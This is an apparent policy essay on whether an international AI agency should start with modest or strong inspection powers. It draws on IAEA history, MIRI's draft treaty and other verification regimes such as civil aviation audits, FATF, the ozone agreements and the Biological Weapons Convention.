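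A weak agency may also give governments an excuse to do less. A minister asked about AI risk can point to the agency and say that experts are working on it. Roberts and colleagues provide a suggestive example. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. By early 2023, fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice, and the rest suffered no penalty. This shows that governments will sign something and then do little about it, but not that they would have done more without the recommendation, as the excuse theory requires.

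The last mechanism concerns scope. Maas warns that regulators settle into niches, which then determine how everyone sees the problem. Military AI is the obvious candidate for exclusion, because diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in a separate UN forum since 2014. An agency for civilian AI alone would be easier to found, but the same model can help a company fix its software and an army attack someone else's, and a state could avoid inspection by calling a training run military.

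Nuclear testing shows how long such a gap can last. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect from a distance. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap the size of underground tests in 1974. Governments did not complete a treaty banning them until 1996, and it has still not come into force. The 1963 treaty did stop its members from testing in the atmosphere, though, and insisting on a complete ban might have left them with no treaty at all.

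A weak AI agency might also become the template for the next one. Maas cites research finding that governments model new international organisations on existing ones, partly to save effort and reduce uncertainty.

### Does path dependence favour a strong start?

All of these mechanisms can affect strong agencies too. Peter Cihon, Maas and Luke Kemp compared a single central body for AI with a looser collection of many bodies. As Maas summarises their work, a central body has more political authority and makes it easier for states to take part, but it tends to be slow and brittle. It also has to choose between broad membership and strict rules. If it wants everyone to join, it has to settle for rules that its least willing member will accept.

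The choice between breadth and depth supports the critics of a modest start, because an agency that admits many members at first will find it harder to get them to agree on inspection later. But the brittleness of central bodies counts against the critics. Roberts and colleagues, citing Cihon, Maas and Kemp, warn that the mandates of such bodies often break under change, and that AI's pace makes this more likely. A strong agency with a charter built around large data centres would struggle if developers stopped needing them, because it might have hundreds of inspectors with legal rights to enter those centres but not the places where AI was then being developed.

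Path dependence makes institutions persist, but it doesn't necessarily keep them weak, because early cooperation may build momentum. Roberts and colleagues argue for strengthening and coordinating existing bodies, so that small successes build trust and lead to more. They draw on climate policy, where governments turned to a more decentralised approach after the 2009 Copenhagen summit failed to produce a meaningful global agreement. They admit that AI involves more competition between states, so cooperation may be harder. The mechanisms of entrenchment are all plausible, but only a record of what has happened to other weak organisations could show whether they usually stay weak or grow stronger.

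### Inspectors from the first day

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement is the most detailed plan for a strong start. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers had learned to do it safely, which could take decades. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which other countries might join later. A Coalition Technical Body with its own Director-General would do the daily work.

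Members would begin by declaring their hardware. The draft covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, members would bring all such clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they were, under private ownership. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to their installation in a declared facility.

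What a developer could then do would depend on the number of calculations in a training run:

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> calculations | No report or approval |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | The state reports the run in advance, with all code and data; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
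| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited, apart from special exceptions |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Prohibited |

The hardware limit makes the training limits harder to evade. Sixteen H100s running continuously would take about a week to reach the lower training threshold but two years to reach the upper one, so an undeclared cluster would be of little use for prohibited training. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, which used about three times as much computation as the limit allows.

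The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, because better algorithms could make up for fewer chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Members would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

A member that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. If the Council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Each country could receive up to 20 of these visits a year.

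An accused state would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. They could also do this to countries outside the agreement, and the Council would review the action afterwards. A country that wanted to leave would give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters before going.

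This is far more than the IAEA has ever had, but the draft has a major flaw. The Council acts by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either could block a challenge inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had cheated. Article III of an earlier MIRI text, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allowed a majority vote on some changes when the council could not reach consensus within 24 hours, but a majority in a council of two would still require both members.

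The two powers would therefore rely on inspectors already stationed at declared sites, their own intelligence services and, as a last resort, the threat of force to hold each other to the agreement. Scher and colleagues intend much of this. They expect each government to insist on drawing its own conclusions, so the draft gives both everything the technical body learns. But this arrangement means that even an agency that starts out very strong gives its most important members a veto over change, which is the first of the mechanisms that critics fear in a weak agency.

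*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, puts more of the early burden on national governments. In the first phase, Safety, countries would immediately pass laws and create institutions to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. National regulators would license the most powerful models and could shut down a training run or, in extreme cases, dissolve a company. The second phase, Stability, would build international institutions strong enough to stop rivalry between states or a rogue developer from making these controls collapse. The third, Flourishing, would develop the science needed for transformative AI under human control.

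This order lets a parliament pass a law without waiting for a rival to ratify anything. But at first, each country has to trust that the others' regulators are independent and competent enough to enforce the rules.

### If nobody signs

Supporters of a modest start can reply that a strong treaty allows no verification if nobody signs it. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement. They also list some of its drawbacks, including giving up the American lead in AI, losses for industry and financial markets, and the risk that inspectors will leak secrets.

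MIRI's *Summary* (2026) answers that governments often lack the will for a policy until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a near miss or a surge of public pressure. There is some support for this in the nuclear literature, where Hatz concludes that transformative technologies can briefly make ambitious proposals politically viable, though most such proposals still fail. Supporters of a modest start are also counting on a crisis, but they want a trained agency to be ready for it, while MIRI wants a finished treaty text. Governments could prepare both, unless the agency's members had by then become attached to the limits on its powers.

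The main obstacle to a strong agency is getting both the United States and China to join, rather than getting every country to join. MIRI argues that a coalition could deter and detect violations elsewhere if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A strong treaty signed by fifty countries would therefore not be enough without both China and the United States.

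It is less convincing against strong starts in general, because MIRI's draft combines inspection with a halt to frontier development. A government could reject the halt and still accept a register of chips and short-notice visits. *New AI safety treaty paper out* announces a proposed conditional treaty that is closer to this. Its methods include routine and challenge inspections, and states would pause model development "where required". As with the Baruch Plan, a refusal of MIRI's draft would not mean that governments would refuse every agency with inspectors.

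### Methods that aren't ready

A second reply is that powers built on immature methods could discredit the agency. If inspectors approved a data centre that turned out to be running a banned project, or accused an innocent company, governments might stop believing their reports. An agency that waited until its methods worked would avoid this. In a related argument, Afina and Lewis say governments should consider the gravest risks step by step as evidence comes in, and warn that moving too fast to control AI could also do harm. They also argue that IAEA-style safeguards would not work at all, because AI is essentially software and leaves no measurable traces like those of enriched uranium.

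That objection is weaker against plans that track chips, which are physical objects made in a few factories. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that checking compliance with rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Still, a strong agency founded tomorrow would have the right to enter data centres some time before it could reliably tell what the chips inside were computing.

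MIRI would deal with that gap by shutting down any facility whose chips inspectors could not verify. This would guard against cheating, but it would penalise data centre owners for the agency's technical shortcomings. Mistakes and delays would quickly turn them against the agency. The conditional treaty proposal is more cautious about technology, making its use of tracking hardware depend on further research.

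Everyone will also never agree at any one moment that the methods are mature. According to War on the Rocks, the rival figures for inspections in the test-ban talks were political judgements, not scientific findings. Each government had decided how much uncertainty it could accept. A state that doesn't want inspectors can always call for more research, so waiting for better methods can itself entrench the agency's weakness.

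### When the arguments conflict

The time argument can also count against a strong start. Scher and colleagues note that the 1991 treaty cutting American and Soviet nuclear arsenals took nine years of intermittent negotiation. Even the IAEA's much weaker arrangement took three and a half years from Eisenhower's speech to a Statute in force. MIRI's 120-day deadline for registering chips would begin only after governments had negotiated and ratified the agreement.

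A strong start therefore wins on time only under this condition:

*time to get a strong agency working < time until the danger arrives < time for a modest agency to gain inspection*

Suppose an agency designed to be strong from the start would take six years to set up, and one that started weak would take fifteen years to become strong. If the danger is ten years away, only the first would be ready in time. If it is two years away, neither would be. If it is twenty-five years away, both could be, and the case for a strong start then depends on the risk that early weakness becomes entrenched, so that the second agency takes fifty years to become strong or never does. The six and fifteen years are only illustrative. A frightening incident could shorten both, and worse relations between Washington and Beijing could lengthen them.

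The people most worried about time often believe the danger is very close. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that leading developers could cross critical thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. If that is right, an agency that governments begin negotiating now is unlikely to start inspections soon enough. National laws and intelligence work would be quicker. Scher and colleagues think investigators could locate the large data centres in days or weeks, without waiting for an international organisation to hire staff.

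MIRI doesn't expect governments to go straight to its treaty. It sketches a possible route in which the United States and China first make a joint declaration, start tracking chips at home and fund verification research. They then warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits. These first steps are as modest as anything Belfield proposes. But they would not create a permanent agency before its members had agreed to inspection, so there would be fewer jobs and budgets to defend.

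The two arguments support conflicting approaches to negotiation. If a weak agency is likely to stay weak, negotiators have reason to hold out for a charter that includes inspection, even if the talks take years. But the risk of running out of time favors whatever governments will sign soonest, which will probably be a charter without inspectors.

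## What made the IAEA stronger, and what the delay cost

The IAEA's history supports starting an AI agency with modest powers only if the IAEA's weak early years helped cause its later strength. Its growth might instead have come from powers that the founders had already written into the Statute, or from changes in world politics that the agency did little to bring about.

### The powers in Article XII

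Article XII of the IAEA's Statute allows the agency, wherever safeguards apply, to examine and approve a plant's design, require operating records and call for progress reports. The access that Japan granted in 1959, to all places and data at all times, came directly from this article. A state may send escorts with the inspectors, but the escorts must not slow them down.

The article lets the agency require a state to deposit with it any plutonium beyond what the state needs for reactors and research, to prevent stockpiling. This power would look ambitious even today. Members discussed how to put it into practice from 1978 to 1982 but could not agree. It is still a dormant power, one that a founding text contains but that stays unused until members agree to use it.

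These rights apply only where states have asked for the agency's help or safeguards, so joining the IAEA doesn't oblige a state to accept any inspectors. Members even decide what information to share, as each "should" hand over whatever it thinks would be helpful.

The IAEA also had the right to inspect long before it had methods for doing so. According to Sokolski (2025), in *IAEA Inspections and Safeguards*, US congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 established that no safeguards procedures were available. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace* notes that the agency hired its first inspector two years after it was founded.

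Two other clauses became very important later. Article XIV requires all members to share the cost of safeguards, so even a government that disliked inspection had to help pay for it. Article III allows the agency to apply safeguards to any "multilateral arrangement" whose parties ask for them. In 1957 that phrase probably suggested a few countries sharing a reactor, but in 1970 it let the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty give the IAEA the job of checking nearly all of them.

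The biggest expansion in the agency's history therefore needed no change to its charter. That was lucky, because the charter is hard to change. Two-thirds of the members voting at the General Conference must approve an amendment, and then two-thirds of all members must ratify it at home. In 1999 the conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board of Governors from 35 members to 43. The Board still had 35 members when it met in November 2026 (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

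Governments would presumably approve an amendment on inspection faster than one on board seats, and they could always write a separate treaty. But an AI agency whose charter left out inspection would need one or the other, whereas the IAEA's statute provided for inspection from the start.

### Washington and Moscow

The powers went largely unused at first because the members disagreed about using them. Fischer called the stages of the agency's growth "products of the times", and the events of the 1960s support his view.

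The timing only partly supports Backovsky and Bryson's view that China's first nuclear test did much to strengthen the IAEA. China tested its bomb in October 1964, but the Soviet Union had dropped its opposition to safeguards in June 1963, and the Board had extended them to large reactors in February 1964. Governments were worried about the spread of nuclear weapons well before the test. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. The Soviet government was particularly afraid of a West German bomb.

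It is less clear why Moscow changed its mind when it did. Reyes (2024), in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*, complains that even the main independent history of the agency contains too little on how the Soviets went from fearing safeguards to supporting them. It seems safe to say that the superpowers were moving towards each other before China's test, which then made a treaty more urgent.

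A committee of eighteen nations negotiated that treaty in Geneva, and the IAEA had no part in drafting it. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, which Reyes describes as a fait accompli for everyone else. The two countries had left the article on safeguards blank because they could not yet agree whether Euratom's inspectors, who worked for the states they inspected, could stand in for the IAEA's. They filled in the article in January 1968.

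The treaty then obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive safeguards, which the Board had no power to impose. However well the IAEA did its work, it could not have secured that obligation if either superpower had opposed it. The equivalent for AI would be for the US and Chinese governments to change their minds, and it's hard to see how a small agency could bring that about.

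### What the agency contributed

*Inspectors for Peace* (Roehrlich, 2022) makes the best case that the agency played a role in its own strengthening. It describes the IAEA in its first decade as mainly a scientific body, and argues that promoting nuclear technology helped the agency become an inspectorate. States joined because they wanted reactors, isotopes and training. The agency therefore had a large and varied membership by the time it needed one, and checks on nuclear material looked less like a scheme of the two superpowers. Scientists and diplomats from countries hostile to each other also had a reason to keep meeting.

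This argument has some gaps. In *Roundtable Review 15-24* (Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024), a set of reviews with a reply by Roehrlich, the historian Akira Kurosaki points out that Roehrlich judges the agency's success by whether it survived and kept its legitimacy, which is separate from whether it stopped anyone from building a bomb. Kurosaki also questions whether the agency would have withered if it had shared less technology. Roehrlich replies that this is mostly an academic question, since the Statute committed the agency to both sharing technology and preventing its military use. She agrees that she did not try to measure the agency's effect on the spread of weapons.

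The members who came for technology could also obstruct efforts to strengthen the agency. Another reviewer, Toshihiro Higuchi, explains that from the 1970s many developing countries formed a bloc that repeatedly resisted stronger safeguards and asked for more technical help. Critics of a modest AI agency predict much the same problem.

So what would have happened if there had been no IAEA in 1968? The superpowers would probably still have wanted a treaty. They would have needed someone to check it, and none of the alternatives was attractive:

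- **Suppliers could have inspected their own customers.** The United States already did this in many countries, but few non-aligned governments would have accepted American inspectors as the permanent police of a world treaty.
- **Regional bodies could have inspected their own members.** Moscow objected to this in the case of Euratom, most of whose members were American allies.
- **Negotiators could have founded a new agency.** They would have had to settle its votes, budget and staff, and the IAEA's own founding had taken three and a half years.

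The IAEA had both superpowers on its Board, an inspectorate and written procedures for most kinds of plant. When Latin American governments banned nuclear weapons from their region in 1967, they created their own organisation to run the ban but still gave the IAEA the job of safeguards. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, a committee needed only about nine months to write the model agreement for comprehensive safeguards. Without the work of the 1960s, this would surely have taken longer, perhaps several years longer.

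This benefit is real but smaller than some supporters of a modest start have in mind. The agency's early work sped up an inspection system that the great powers had decided to create. The useful part of that work was inspection itself, as in Norway and at West Valley, so an AI agency that only gave advice and training would get no such practice.

### Iraq's hidden programme

The designers of the 1971 system expected a cheating state to divert material from a declared plant. They paid less attention to the possibility that a state might build a second, secret nuclear industry, as Iraq did. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and accounted for all the declared fuel.

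In 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go anywhere. Within months they uncovered a large effort to enrich uranium. One method used giant electromagnets, a technique the United States had given up after the Second World War. Some of the secret work had gone on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings inspectors had no routine right to enter.

The agency first responded by using powers it already had. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the IAEA could demand special inspections at undeclared sites, a right in the model agreement since 1971. It also asked states to hand over designs for new plants much earlier. Previously, a state could normally wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It must now report a plant as soon as it decides to build it.

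North Korea soon challenged the first of these powers. In 1992 the agency's samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported the country to the Security Council, but inspectors did not get into the sites. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

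Other changes needed new consent from each state. In May 1997 the Board approved the model Additional Protocol. Under it, a state tells the IAEA about much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, relevant research and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice and take samples from surfaces, soil or water to look for traces of secret work. But the Additional Protocol is voluntary, and a state that has not brought it into force has no permanent obligation to provide this information or access.

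People who favour a modest start can point out that the agency survived a humiliating failure in Iraq and repaired much of the damage within six years. It could learn from that failure because it already existed, with staff who understood what had gone wrong and a Board that could act by majority vote. Only a year after the discoveries in Iraq, the agency used laboratory analysis to show that North Korea had made a false statement.

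Critics point to the twenty years before 1991, when inspectors had only narrow routine access. Western European governments had insisted on this in 1971, and the limits stayed in place until a war fought for other reasons exposed Iraq's secret weapons program. According to Roehrlich, the agency knew about the weaknesses in its safeguards before the late 1990s, but its members lacked the political will to fix them. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it might well have finished a bomb while inspectors were certifying its fuel. The world had time to recover from that mistake, and critics doubt it would have time to recover from a similar one with AI.

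The critics have the stronger argument here, since the early limits did last and it took a shock to loosen them, but this history doesn't quite prove their case. The system that failed in Iraq was already ambitious, because members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been bound to accept inspection from the start. Its flaw was the limit on where inspectors could look. An AI agency that started strong could make the same mistake if, for instance, it inspected every registered data centre thoroughly but never searched for unregistered ones.

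The IAEA had a comprehensive verification system on paper after about fifteen years, but it had no broad tools for finding secret activity until forty years after its founding. Melina Buns, another reviewer in the roundtable, notes that people came to know the agency as the world's "nuclear watchdog" only around 2000.

### Locked out in Iran

Iran has since shown that inspectors can lose powers they have gained. It signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it until February 2006, but never ratified it. Iran applied the protocol again under the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. President Trump withdrew the United States from that deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol for the second time. It also stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities, although the IAEA regards that notice as a legal duty, and shut inspectors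 out of the workshops where it made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

The IAEA still had regular access to Iran's declared nuclear sites under the ordinary safeguards agreement that has bound Iran since 1974, but that access mostly ended in June 2025. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of the agreement, and the same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

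The more worrying gap is in uranium that the agency used to watch closely. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent when the bombing started, and its inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of that. Weapons usually need about 90 per cent, which is a short technical step away. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors have not seen it since the attacks, although they should check such material every month, as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes.

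Diplomacy briefly restored a little access. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran declared it void in November, on the day the Board passed another resolution about its programme. Newsday reported in February 2026 that inspectors had visited almost all of the undamaged sites at least once. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. In the months that followed, the agency inspected only the Bushehr power station. It has had to monitor everything else through commercial satellite images, which show, for example, vehicles coming and going at the entrance to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored enriched uranium.

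Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. It has also complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and wants assurance that what inspectors learn will stay confidential. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this stonewalling and say there's no technical reason for the delay. The IAEA says a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

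Iran is evidence that the IAEA can never take a state's consent for granted, even after nearly seventy years. The agency's modest start is not really to blame for its difficulties there. Its legal rights in Iran are far wider than any it had in the 1960s, and a stronger charter in 1957 would not have got inspectors into the tunnels at Isfahan.

Iran is also an awkward case for anyone who would back up inspections with force, as MIRI's draft treaty would by allowing members to bomb a data centre as a last resort. The strikes on Iran wrecked its enrichment plants but left the IAEA with no idea where the uranium was. Iran had already restricted the inspectors before the attacks, so bombing didn't create the whole problem. But a government that feared an attack might be equally reluctant to tell inspectors where its data centres were.

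### Four new nuclear states

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons before the IAEA opened. Four more states acquired a weapon or tested a nuclear device between 1957 and 1974.

| State | First test or weapon | Main help from abroad | Outside checks on the source of the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Test in February 1960 | Little; mostly its own reactors | None |
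| China | Test in October 1964 | Soviet equipment and advice, until about 1960 | None; China joined the IAEA only in 1984 |
| Israel | Weapon by about 1967, never officially confirmed | French reactor and reprocessing plant, Norwegian heavy water | American visits, but no IAEA safeguards |
| India | Test in May 1974 | Canadian reactor, American heavy water | None |

It would be unfair to blame the agency's slow growth for all four. France was already well on the way to a bomb in 1957, and China was not a member. Neither government would have joined an agency that could stop it. Yet both benefited from the delay. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so two of the five members with that status qualified before the IAEA had any rules for inspecting reprocessing plants. Companies or governments that reach a dangerous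 level of AI before rules are in place might hope for a similar exemption.

It is harder to judge whether a stronger IAEA would have made a difference in Israel. The American experts who visited its reactor at Dimona during the 1960s never found the underground plant where Israel separated plutonium. IAEA inspectors with full Article XII rights might have found it, but Israel would have had to let them in, and there's little reason to think it would have. A strong agency could have had more effect on Israel's suppliers. If France and Norway had been required to demand safeguards on all their nuclear exports, Israel would have found it much harder to get what it needed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty imposed a similar duty on its members in 1970.

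India's bomb is the usual example of what went wrong. Canada supplied a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but nobody had the right to check. It then took plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, exploded it under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974, and called the explosion peaceful. Two IAEA inspectors were in the country at the time, and Reyes reports that one of them, Dimitri Perricos, learned of the test from the newspapers. They were entitled to inspect other Indian plants, but not CIRUS.

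The dates are a problem for both sides, however. Canada agreed to supply the CIRUS reactor in April 1956, six months before governments approved the IAEA's Statute, so even an agency with inspectors ready on its first day would have been too late to shape that deal. It could have inspected CIRUS afterwards only if India had agreed, and India led the opposition to safeguards in those years.

The more basic mistake was to share the technology before anyone could check how it was used. According to Fischer (2007), the American, British and Canadian leaders offered in November 1945 to share atomic knowledge only once acceptable safeguards had been devised. But eleven years later, Canada and the United States were helping India in return for a promise of peaceful use. The nearest parallel for AI may be the export of advanced chips, since a seller can require inspections as a condition of the first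 shipment much more easily than it can ask for them once the chips are running.

### Does civilian help spread weapons?

India's case raises a broader worry about agencies that both promote and police a technology. If civilian help makes weapons programmes more likely, the IAEA may have spent its early years adding to the problem it was later asked to solve. Roehrlich accepts that there's a link, according to Reyes, who calls it one of the book's "inconvenient truths". Political scientists who have tried to measure the link don't all agree.

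Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) is the best-known study. It compares countries year by year, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that had received more nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they also faced military threats. The explanation is that trained people and working reactors make a bomb look cheaper and more achievable to a leader who is already frightened.

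Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) is more relevant here because it studied the IAEA's own technical assistance. They separated projects on the nuclear fuel cycle (making and processing reactor fuel) from the agency's other assistance, such as in medicine and farming. Countries that received more help with the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

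Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Miller studied nuclear power programmes instead of foreign assistance, and found that their link to weapons had been overstated. A power programme gives a country more technical ability, but it also attracts attention, so other governments are more likely to notice secret weapons work. The country could also lose fuel supplies and foreign contracts if those governments impose sanctions.

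Simple counts fit Miller's view fairly well. About thirty countries run nuclear power stations, but only nine have nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb 27 years before it had a nuclear power station, and Israel has never had one.

The three findings are less contradictory than they look, because a research reactor with a fuel laboratory is very different from a large power station running on imported fuel. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in all this work. A government that secretly wants a bomb has a strong reason to ask for civilian help, so some of Fuhrmann's correlation may reflect what countries wanted before they signed anything. Few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can change the results.

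The IAEA itself probably contributed little to any damage in its early years, since suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly. Brown and Kaplow's distinction is still useful for designing an AI agency meant to spread the benefits of AI. Helping a health ministry use a medical model is a bit like supplying isotopes to a hospital. Handing over the weights of a frontier model, or teaching a government's engineers how to train one, is closer to helping with the fuel cycle, and the agency would want its inspectors in place first.

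## How often weak international bodies gain the power to inspect

The IAEA's Statute provided for inspectors from the start, so its history can't show how often a body founded without them later gets them. The table sets out seven other cases.

| Body or treaty | Checks at the start | Checks added later | Time taken | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation (ICAO) | None in 1947 | Compulsory audits of national regulators, 1999 | 52 years | American assessments of foreign regulators after a crash |
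| Shipping (IMO) | None in 1958 | Compulsory audits of national authorities, 2016 | 58 years | ICAO's example |
| Money laundering (FATF) | None in 1989 | Visits by evaluators from other members, by 1992; blacklist, 2000 | About 3 and 11 years | A few like-minded members who controlled access to finance |
| Ozone layer | None in 1985 | Compulsory self-reporting, agreed in 1987; visits only by invitation | 2 years for reporting; no compulsory visits after 41 | Alarm over the ozone hole |
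| Biological weapons | None in 1975 | Annual declarations, agreed in 1986 | No inspections after 51 years | The United States rejected a draft in 2001 |
| Chemical weapons (OPCW) | Routine and short-notice inspections in 1997 | Power to name those responsible for attacks, 2018 | 21 years | Attacks in Syria |
| Nuclear test ban | Sensors and inspections, agreed in 1996 | Sensors now work, but inspections must wait until the treaty takes effect | Still waiting after 30 years | Nine required states are not ratified members |

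### Audits of aviation regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for international flights. Its founding treaty, which took effect in 1947, requires each country to tell ICAO where its rules differ from a standard. For about fifty years, ICAO sent nobody to check whether countries were applying the standards.

The pressure to change this came from the United States. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and crashed, killing 73 people. American officials began to ask whether foreign regulators were doing their jobs, and from 1992 they formally assessed them against ICAO's standards. If a regulator failed, its country's airlines could not add routes to the United States. This gave governments that resented being assessed by the United States a reason to prefer assessment by an international body.

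The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) began offering voluntary, confidential assessments of countries' aviation safety oversight in 1996. Its assembly voted in 1998 to make them compulsory, and the new audits began in January 1999. Auditors look at a country's aviation laws, the number and training of its inspectors, and how it licenses pilots and airlines. They had visited nearly every member by 2004. ICAO can't fine anyone, so the real penalty is still that the United States or the European Union may keep a country's airlines out.

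None of this required an amendment to the founding treaty, which is encouraging for an agency that starts weak. But aviation audits are an easy kind of verification, because a country with a bad regulator is usually short of money or trained staff and has little reason to run an airline in secret. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that some AI proposals would have an international body certify national regulators in a similar way. Such auditors might discover that a regulator had too few engineers, but they would be unlikely to find an undeclared data centre.

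The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which does for shipping roughly what ICAO does for aviation, later did the same. It ran voluntary audits for about ten years before making them compulsory in 2016.

### Money laundering and access to banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gained inspection powers much faster. The G7 governments created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, without a treaty and with only 16 members. In 1990 it published forty nonbinding recommendations. By 1992 its members were sending teams of experts to evaluate one another's laws and how well those laws worked.

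FATF then began to impose penalties. In 1996 it told banks to take special care over business with Turkey, a member that had no law against money laundering, and Turkey passed one within about two months. In 2000 FATF published a blacklist of 15 countries and territories, none of which was a member at the time. More than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its standards and accept evaluations from FATF or one of its regional partners.

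FATF is the best example for people who favour a modest start, since it had almost no legal authority, yet it was checking its members within three years. It had two advantages that an AI agency might lack. Its founders were few and mostly agreed, and together they controlled the financial centres that everyone else needed. If a country refused to cooperate, foreign banks might delay or reject its payments. Belfield's idea of linking membership of an AI agency to the supply of advanced chips would give members similar power over non-members.

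FATF's evaluators, though, spend only about two weeks in a country, mostly interviewing officials and bankers who have had months to prepare. They also have less influence over the strongest members. In 2016 they gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on revealing who owns companies, but FATF did not put the country on any of its lists.

### Tougher ozone rules without inspectors

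The ozone agreements are probably the most popular example of a weak start that worked. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and share information about damage to the ozone layer, but set no limits on the chemicals responsible. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chemicals, CFCs, by about the end of the century. In 1990 its members agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996.

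The ozone regime's obligations became far stricter in seven years, but its checks on compliance did not. Members report their own production, imports and exports to a secretariat, and a committee of ten members examines suspected violations. The committee can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. The regime is good evidence that a weak agreement can become a demanding one, but it never gained a compulsory power to inspect.

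The Montreal Protocol could manage without inspectors partly because the chemicals it controls escape into the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there then cracked down, and emissions fell. Training a prohibited AI model releases no comparable gas that outside stations could measure.

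### Biological and chemical weapons

Until the late 1960s, diplomats discussed biological and chemical weapons together. In 1968, Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because agreement looked easier. The two treaties that resulted come closest in this field to a direct comparison between a modest start and a strong one.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can consult that country or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Wasil and colleagues point out that defectors revealed the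 programme, which the convention had not detected.

Members tried to repair this. In 1986 they agreed to exchange annual declarations about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but for many years fewer than half sent one. A group of government experts studied possible verification methods in 1992 and 1993, and formal talks on a protocol with declarations and visits began in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that visits would not catch cheats and could expose secrets from its companies and defence research. Because the talks ran by consensus, its rejection ended them. The convention still has no inspectors and only a handful of permanent staff.

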